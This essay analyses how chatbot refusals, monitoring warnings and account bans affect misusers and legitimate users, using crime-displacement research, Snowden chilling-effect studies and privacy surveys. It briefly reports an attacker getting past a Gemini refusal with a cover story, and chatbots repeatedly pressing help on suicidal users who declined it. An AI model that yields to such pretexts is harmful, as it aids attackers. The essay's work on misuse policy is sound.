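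*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, describes a state-backed hacking group that asked the company's Gemini model for a tool to launch denial-of-service attacks. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session without trying again. A later Google report from the same year describes an attacker linked to China who got past a refusal by returning with a cover story, then kept using it in later requests. Like the misuser in the earlier calculation, the attacker seems to have learned more from one success than from the refusal.

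These cases can't show how common displacement is. The companies choose which ones to publish, and WDBO quotes Anthropic's caution that its examples "aren't typical misuse". The reports also miss anyone who moved to a downloaded model and never returned.

### How often crime moves

Later research supports Clarke's account that displacement is usually limited. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which included 574 observations of whether crime had moved. They found some displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can occur when offenders don't know where a measure ends and so avoid a wider area than they need to. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the two effects with the original reduction.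 In those, when crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction.

Action by one company could also reduce misuse of other companies' chatbots. OpenAI tells other companies about the groups it disrupts, so they can look for the same people. Someone banned by one company may also assume that its competitors know about the ban, even if they don't. A refusal that truthfully mentioned this sharing would make other monitored services look riskier too, but not downloaded models.

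Results from physical places may therefore be too optimistic for AI, especially because changing chatbots is so easy. Displacement is also harder to detect with AI. The evaluators in Guerette and Bowers's review could more easily have noticed extra burglaries in the next street than an AI company could notice requests on somebody else's computer.

Online communities are a closer comparison, since their members, like AI users, can move with a few clicks. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. After Reddit acted against them, both communities moved to their own websites, where they had fewer active users, newcomers and posts. But the users from the Trump forum became more hostile by several measures, so the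 researchers warn that a smaller community may also be more extreme.

When a forum moves and most of its members stay behind, it loses much of its value because fewer people read and answer posts. An AI model's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it, so moving to another model should deter fewer people than moving to another forum, at least if they have the skill and equipment to run the model. Still, small obstacles can deter a surprising number of casual offenders. Most customers of one attack-for-hire service were deterred when they could no longer pay through PayPal.

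### When a warning makes things worse

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a chatbot and each has a 10% chance of success, so ten succeed on average. The company then adds a warning to its refusals, and 30 of the 100 leave. Ten give up, and the other 20 switch to an open-weight model that gives them what they want 80% of the time.

Seven of the 70 users who stay succeed, as do 16 of the 20 who switch. Total successes rise from 10 to 23, although two-thirds of the people who left would have had to do some extra work. The company sees successes fall from 10 to 7 in its own logs, so the warning looks like a 30% improvement.

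This assumes that success with either tool does the same harm. If the other model is weaker, it may produce a clumsier phishing email or code that works less often. Let *h* be the harm from one success with the other tool, as a share of the harm from one success with the chatbot. The total harm after the warning is then

7 + 16*h*,

compared with 10 before it.

| Harm from a success with the other tool (*h*) | Total harm after the warning |
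|---|---|
| 100% | 23 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 8.6 |
| 0% | 7 |

The warning reduces harm only if *h* is below 3/16, or about 19%. More generally, let *L* be the number of people who leave, *D* the number of those who switch, *p* their chance of success with the chatbot and *a* their chance with the other tool. The warning helps if

*D* × *a* × *h* < *L* × *p*.

If the two tools are equally powerful, at most three of the 30 people can switch before the warning does more harm than good.

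The right-hand side shrinks as the chatbot gets better at refusing. If *p* were 1%, the 30 people who leave would have had only 0.3 successes between them, while one person switching to an equally powerful tool would add 0.8. A company whose model almost never complies with misuse requests therefore has the least to gain from scaring misusers away. Its refusals will also drive some people to other tools even if they contain no warning, whatever words the company chooses.

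The value of *h* probably varies a lot between kinds of misuse. In one Russian-linked operation, ChatGPT wrote seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to the accounts' follower counts. A weaker model might do nearly as much harm with this kind of propaganda, because the writing didn't limit its reach. The campaign against Takaichi attracted almost no attention, but its operators' lack of an audience explains that at least as well as their lack of help from ChatGPT.

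Hacking may be different. Anthropic's analysis of the 832 banned accounts found that attackers are using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. A weaker model is more likely to fail at these stages, so attackers who have to switch to one would lose more.

The example also treats all misusers alike, but those who leave because of one sentence are probably less committed than the rest and less willing to set up a model of their own. If only two of the 30 switched, total harm would fall from 10 to 8.6, even if their new tool were equally powerful. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on the share who switch, which nobody has measured.

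### Threats that follow the user

A warning about penalties on one service makes only that service less attractive, while a reason not to commit the offence at all applies to every tool. In the earlier example, a monitoring warning led the misuser to switch to a second chatbot. Suppose a refusal instead makes them feel guilty enough that any attempt is worth 4 less to them. The value of trying again falls from 3 to −1 on the first chatbot and from 2 to −2 on the second, so they give up.

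The same should be true of information about the law. "This would be fraud" applies whichever model writes the email, while "we may suspend your account" applies only to one company's service. Someone who learns from a refusal that an act is illegal will still know it after switching to another model. But appeals to conscience and statements of law have had mixed results in the experiments on tax evaders and attack-for-hire customers, and a professional fraudster will ignore both. A company may therefore have to choose between a warning that sends users elsewhere and a message that most of them disregard.

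Offering a lawful alternative may avoid part of the problem by giving people a reason to stay. Some will accept it, and those who don't are at least still using a service with filters and staff who can act on what they see.

### Losing sight of the misuser

AI companies can ban the accounts of a scam network, share what they have learned and, in an emergency, call the police. They can't do any of this when scammers run a model on their own computers, so users who leave a monitored chatbot for such a model also get away from the people who might have stopped them.

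To include this loss in the worked example, suppose the company catches half of the successful misusers on its chatbot before they do any harm. The ten original successes then cause a harm of 5. After the warning, the seven remaining successes cause 3.5, but nobody intercepts the 16 on the other tool. The total is 3.5 + 16*h*, so the warning helps only if *h* is below about 9%, half the previous limit.

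This is a reason not to threaten people whom the company could otherwise watch, but watching them helps only if the company acts on what it sees. OpenAI's failure to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge account shows that a company may not. Watching also means leaving the person with access to a capable model, which will sometimes help them by mistake. If a request could lead to many deaths, one such mistake could outweigh anything the company learns.

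Someone who asks for a clumsy phishing email may be less dangerous, and more useful to investigators, if the company simply refuses and lets them stay on the service. A company has better reasons to close every account it can find when someone repeatedly seeks help with a serious attack, even though that person may go elsewhere. It also has better reasons to tell the police if the danger seems real.

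## Effects on legitimate users

When misuse is rare, most misuse warnings go to legitimate users, even if the filter is rarely wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is misuse, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, the filter flags 950 that are misuse and 9,990 that are legitimate. If every flag triggers a warning, about 91% of the warnings go to legitimate users.

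Let *b* be the share of requests that are misuse, *d* the share of misuse that the filter detects and *e* its error rate on lawful requests. The share of warnings that are mistaken is then

*e*(1 − *b*) / [*e*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

| Error rate on lawful requests | Correct warnings | Mistaken warnings | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 10% |

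If 1 request in 1,000 is misuse and the system wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, 91% of warnings would go to legitimate users even if the system caught every harmful request. Wrongly flagging fewer legitimate requests would reduce this share much more than catching more misuse would, but the share also depends on how rare misuse is. If only 1 request in 10,000 were misuse, 91% of warnings would be mistaken even if the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate requests.

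These rates are invented. The formula uses the error rate on ordinary traffic, and scores from tests of wrongful refusal can't be substituted directly because those tests often use prompts that researchers picked for sounding dangerous. Anthropic's ban figures give a rough idea of how often a company's enforcement goes wrong. In the first half of 2026, it overturned 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%. But 11% of appeals succeeded, and if unappealed bans were mistaken equally often, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total. The true number is probably in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

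A mistaken warning does little harm if the reader ignores it. Suppose a sentence about monitoring cuts the share of people who write again after a refusal from 14% to 10%, as estimated earlier from the decoy sites. It would prevent about 40 retries among the 950 correctly flagged requests, but it would also reach 9,990 innocent readers. If more than about 1 in 250 of those readers then gave up a lawful question, the warning would prevent more lawful questions than retries. Preventing one retry could matter far more than losing one question, especially if the request was for help with a serious attack, but even a weak chilling effect is important when there are so many innocent readers.

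### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known evidence that people change lawful behaviour when they learn of surveillance comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. The study tracked monthly views of 48 English articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terms that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

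The design, called an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (months since the start) + *β*₂ × (1 after the event, 0 before) + *β*₃ × (months since the event).

*β*₂ is the sudden jump or fall at the event, and *β*₃ is the change in the monthly trend. The table gives *β*₂ as a share of views in May 2013.

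| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −34% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | −24% |
| 30 that raters found more privacy-sensitive | −26% |
| 23 on US security agencies | −19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Penney removed the Hamas article because its views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

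The effect looks smaller when measured against the comparison groups. Penney subtracts the 15% fall across Wikipedia and attributes the remaining 10 points or so to surveillance. Views of the articles on security agencies, which shouldn't have worried anyone, fell by 19%. Penney calls that fall statistically insignificant, although it is marked as significant in the results table (*p* = 0.010). Correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months reduces it to 7% but leaves the fall for the sensitive terrorism articles at 25%. Views of the terrorism articles therefore fell by about 7 points more than views of the security articles without the correction, and 18 points more with it.

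### The dispute in court

The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US Supreme Court had already ruled that fears of surveillance were too speculative to support a claim, so the foundation needed proof that surveillance had changed what people read. Penney gave evidence for the foundation, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond.

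Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, makes several objections:

- Views of the articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the disclosures.
- Wikipedia's readership dips each summer when students are on holiday, and the model doesn't adjust for this.
- The model allows only one change of direction, in June 2013, and so can find a significant change there even if the turning point came earlier.
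- The article counts leave out mobile phones, which accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia views at the start of the study and 32% at the end.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, had praised the study's care but also pointed out that it left out mobile views. If total readership had stayed level, the shift to phones alone would have cut desktop views by 23% over the whole period. That could explain much of the downward trend after June 2013, but it can't easily explain a sudden fall, because the shift was gradual.

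Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answers that views of each of the four most sensitive articles, including "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", dropped sharply in June. The articles Salzberg had singled out, such as those on Pakistan and Iran, were among the least sensitive. Penney also compared models that placed the break in March, April, May or June and found that the June model fitted best. Salzberg objects that choosing the best of four simple models doesn't help if all four leave out the effects of news and seasons.

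The news makes the figures for the four sensitive articles especially hard to interpret, because people had an obvious reason to read about bombs in April 2013 and views would have fallen once the story faded. Salzberg also extended the data and found that, after a rough adjustment for phone use, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. Both experts were working for a party to the case, but the later data seriously weaken Penney's suggestion that the effect might be permanent. A temporary fall is still plausible, though its size is very uncertain.

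### Searches on Google

In a second study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble, for instance with the US government or a friend. They then compared how searches for more and less sensitive terms changed after 6 June, using a model that controlled for differences between terms, countries and weeks.

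Searches for terms with an above-average risk of government trouble fell by about 2 points on Google's index, where the average for all terms was 13. In the United States, they fell by 3.3 points. Marthews and Tucker summarise the overall effect as roughly 10%, while Penney quotes 5% from the same research. Marthews and Tucker found no fall when they tested June 2012 as a false date for the disclosures, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the result.

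Google's index measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, so nobody can convert the fall into a number of abandoned searches. Many of the terms were mild. The government's watch list includes "agriculture", and its terms averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government. Salzberg notes that a 2017 version of the paper includes an analysis with more adjustments, in which the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a blog post by statisticians, had already called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration" of a small change.

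The public's interest in privacy faded quickly. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked American web users until January 2014 and found that the number using Tor rose by at most 15,000 in the weeks after the disclosures. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but had fallen back by the second week. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because avoiding a topic, unlike using Tor, takes no effort or technical skill.

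People's own accounts suggest a larger effect than the traffic does. Among American adults who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17% told Pew Research Center (2015) that they had changed how they used search engines "a great deal" or "somewhat". Penney's later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked people how they would react to four imagined threats. Many said that government surveillance would make them more cautious about what they wrote or searched for, according to Penney's summary in Slate, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). These respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and they may have overestimated how long they would stay cautious.

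A warning in a refusal could have a smaller effect than the news of Snowden's surveillance disclosures, because companies generally cannot imprison people and no refusal gets months of news coverage. It could also have a larger effect, because it tells a reader that a system has flagged their own question, while the news told people only that someone might be watching everybody.

### What people hold back from chatbots

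People regard their chats as private but often disclose a great deal anyway. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking it above email contents but below phone conversations. Respondents were no more willing to accept chats being shared when the stated purpose was fighting terrorism. A company therefore can't assume that mentioning a good cause will make a monitoring notice welcome.

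*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined how women used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. The women worried about privacy law, and American medical privacy rules do not in fact cover general-purpose chatbots. They still shared sensitive details, partly because they wanted personal answers and partly because the chatbots kept asking follow-up questions. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. Most had done nothing to protect their privacy, though some had limited what they discussed.

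People hold back more noticeably when they can picture who will read their chats. Participants in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) shared a chatbot account with friends, relatives or strangers. Some avoided personal topics, toned down their wording or deleted chats afterwards, and others opened a separate free account for private questions. Some felt more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers who split the cost with them.

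These results suggest that people mostly forget about the company while they are chatting. A monitoring notice would remind them. That might make them as guarded as the people with shared accounts, or they might treat the company as a distant stranger and carry on. Most of this evidence is self-reported. A direct test would be to show the notice to a random half of users and count the lawful but sensitive questions each half asked.

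### People in distress

Someone who asks which medicines are lethal may be a nurse, a worried parent, a poisoner or a person thinking of suicide. A suicidal person who gets a warning written for the poisoner is being treated as a suspect. Some people who used chatbots for mental health support have described feeling insulted or watched after a refusal that misjudged them. An experiment that randomly assigned suicidal people to be accused would be unethical, so evidence about the harm of accusatory language will probably remain indirect.

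Chatbots now respond fairly consistently when a user openly discloses suicidal thoughts, but they differ widely in how long they keep recommending help after the user declines it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The scripted user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion to seek help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. The average number of rejections before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

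More persistence wasn't clearly better. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, whereas the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help included a question about what was stopping them. Some people may not seek help because they fear the police or a hospital, and a sentence about monitoring and reporting could add to that fear. The audit involved no real users, so it can't show which replies lead people to seek help.

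The script also shows a problem with counting repeated requests. A person who says "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" and returns to the subject of suicide is being persistent but isn't misusing the system. Nepal and colleagues note that willingness to get help often falls as symptoms get worse. A rule that issued account warnings for repeated messages about suicide would therefore most affect some of the people in the greatest danger. Companies should not count these conversations as violations or use the language of rule-breaking in their replies.

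### Specialists and repeated flags

Waiting for several flags before giving a warning protects most innocent users, because the same person is seldom flagged by mistake several times. It does much less for people whose work regularly involves dangerous subjects. A security researcher may need to see how an attack works to fix the flaw it exploits. A doctor may ask about overdoses every day, and a teacher preparing a lesson on extremism may need examples of propaganda.

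In an invented population of a million users, each person sends ten requests. There are 1,000 misusers, and the filter catches 95% of their requests. Another 5,000 people are specialists, and it wrongly flags 30% of theirs. For everyone else it wrongly flags 1%. The chance that a person gets at least three flags is

1 − (1 − *e*)¹⁰ − 10*e*(1 − *e*)⁹ − 45*e*²(1 − *e*)⁸,

where *e* is the rate at which the filter flags that person's requests. This comes to about 0.01% for an ordinary user and 62% for a specialist.

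| Who gets a warning | Ordinary users | Specialists | Misusers | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a flag | 95,044 | 4,859 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Anyone with three flags | 113 | 3,086 | 1,000 | 76% |
| The same, exempting the 80% of specialists who have verified their profession | 113 | 617 | 1,000 | 42% |

Requiring three flags spares nearly all ordinary users, but specialists then receive almost all of the mistaken warnings. The calculation treats flags as independent. In practice, an ordinary user who spends an evening on a crime novel may collect several flags for the same harmless reason, so the real benefit would be smaller. A company could reduce this problem by counting only flags from different days or subjects.

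The delay also means that someone who makes only one or two harmful requests never sees a warning, although the model can still refuse the requests. For requests that could lead to many deaths, a company may reasonably decide to act on the first flag, once a person has reviewed it.

Verified access means that a company checks who someone is or where they work and then lets them ask for more. In the example, it removes four-fifths of the mistaken warnings to specialists. It also gives specialists the answers, which no change in a refusal's wording can do. It leaves out people without an employer or licence to point to, such as students, independent researchers and many journalists. Those who qualify have to give up their anonymity, and a criminal who steals or buys a verified account gets a more helpful model. The company would still need to monitor how people used the accounts, though it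 could tell them so when they applied.

### Changing the model without clear notice

Acting without a warning can avoid alarming users, but it can also upset those who notice. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to a different model than the one the user had selected. The company had announced the plan earlier that month, but the app didn't clearly mark each switch. Users who noticed a change in tone complained that OpenAI was overriding their choice and treating them as fragile. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

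There is a reasonable case for switching users to a more careful model without telling them. The more careful model may give a distressed person a better answer, and a notice saying "We have moved you to a safer model" could make them feel judged. The switch also has no chilling effect as long as nobody notices it.

Switching models without telling the user has no deterrent effect either, much as hiding Facebook comments without telling the people who posted them didn't change what those people wrote. People also notice unannounced switches. Marthews and Tucker emphasise that they measured the effect of surveillance becoming widely known, after it had already gone on for years. Secrecy had only delayed the reaction. Users who discover an unannounced switch may also start to wonder whether every odd answer means the company has flagged them. A small label next to the reply would largely prevent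 this suspicion, and it could give the model's name without any claim about the user's state of mind.

### What each design costs innocent users

| Design | Main cost to legitimate users | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral refusal | They don't learn what went wrong | People whose request the model misread |
| Refusal with a reason | They may feel accused if the reason is moral | People in distress |
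| Monitoring statement in every refusal | They may avoid lawful questions | Cautious people with sensitive questions |
| Warning after repeated flags | They may fear losing an account they need | Specialists |
| Verified access | They give up anonymity or can't qualify | Independent researchers and students |
| Unannounced change of model | They can't tell why the answers changed, or object | People discussing emotional subjects |

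For most refusals, a brief reason about the content of the answer seems to burden innocent people least. A nurse who reads "I can't give exact doses because they could be used to hurt someone" learns what the problem is, with no suggestion that she wants to hurt anyone. Mentioning monitoring in every refusal burdens innocent people more, because it reaches the same large group without helping them with their request.

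A threat seems best placed in a warning sent after repeated flags, provided the company exempts conversations about suicide and gives specialists another route. The warning should list the requests that triggered it and describe how to appeal, so that someone writing a thriller can explain them. A vague warning about "suspicious activity" leaves that person guessing which subjects to avoid.

### What users are owed

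Even if monitoring notices discourage some lawful questions, a company that reads people's chats arguably owes them the truth about it. People can't decide sensibly what to disclose if they don't know who may see it. The women who asked about reproductive health had shared details partly because a friendly conversation felt safe. An accurate notice might have led some of them to leave out their names or ask a doctor instead. Not every such change should count as harm, because the notice would have let them respond to a risk that the monitoring created.

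This argument supports a clear explanation that everyone can read before they start. It doesn't require a threat in each refusal or justify exaggeration by a company. A notice that makes users think the police read every chat is as misleading as no notice.

Accuracy also matters for people like the nurse in the earlier example. She put her chance of being punished by mistake at 1% and didn't ask her question, while the misuser carried on. She would have asked if she had put the chance below 0.8%. Instead of a vague warning, a notice could say that staff review some flagged chats for signs of intent to harm, and that a question about doses won't by itself put an account at risk. If the nurse believes this, her estimate falls back below 0.8% and she asks. The company then has to keep its promise, because a single well-publicised ban of a nurse could undo the notice's effect.
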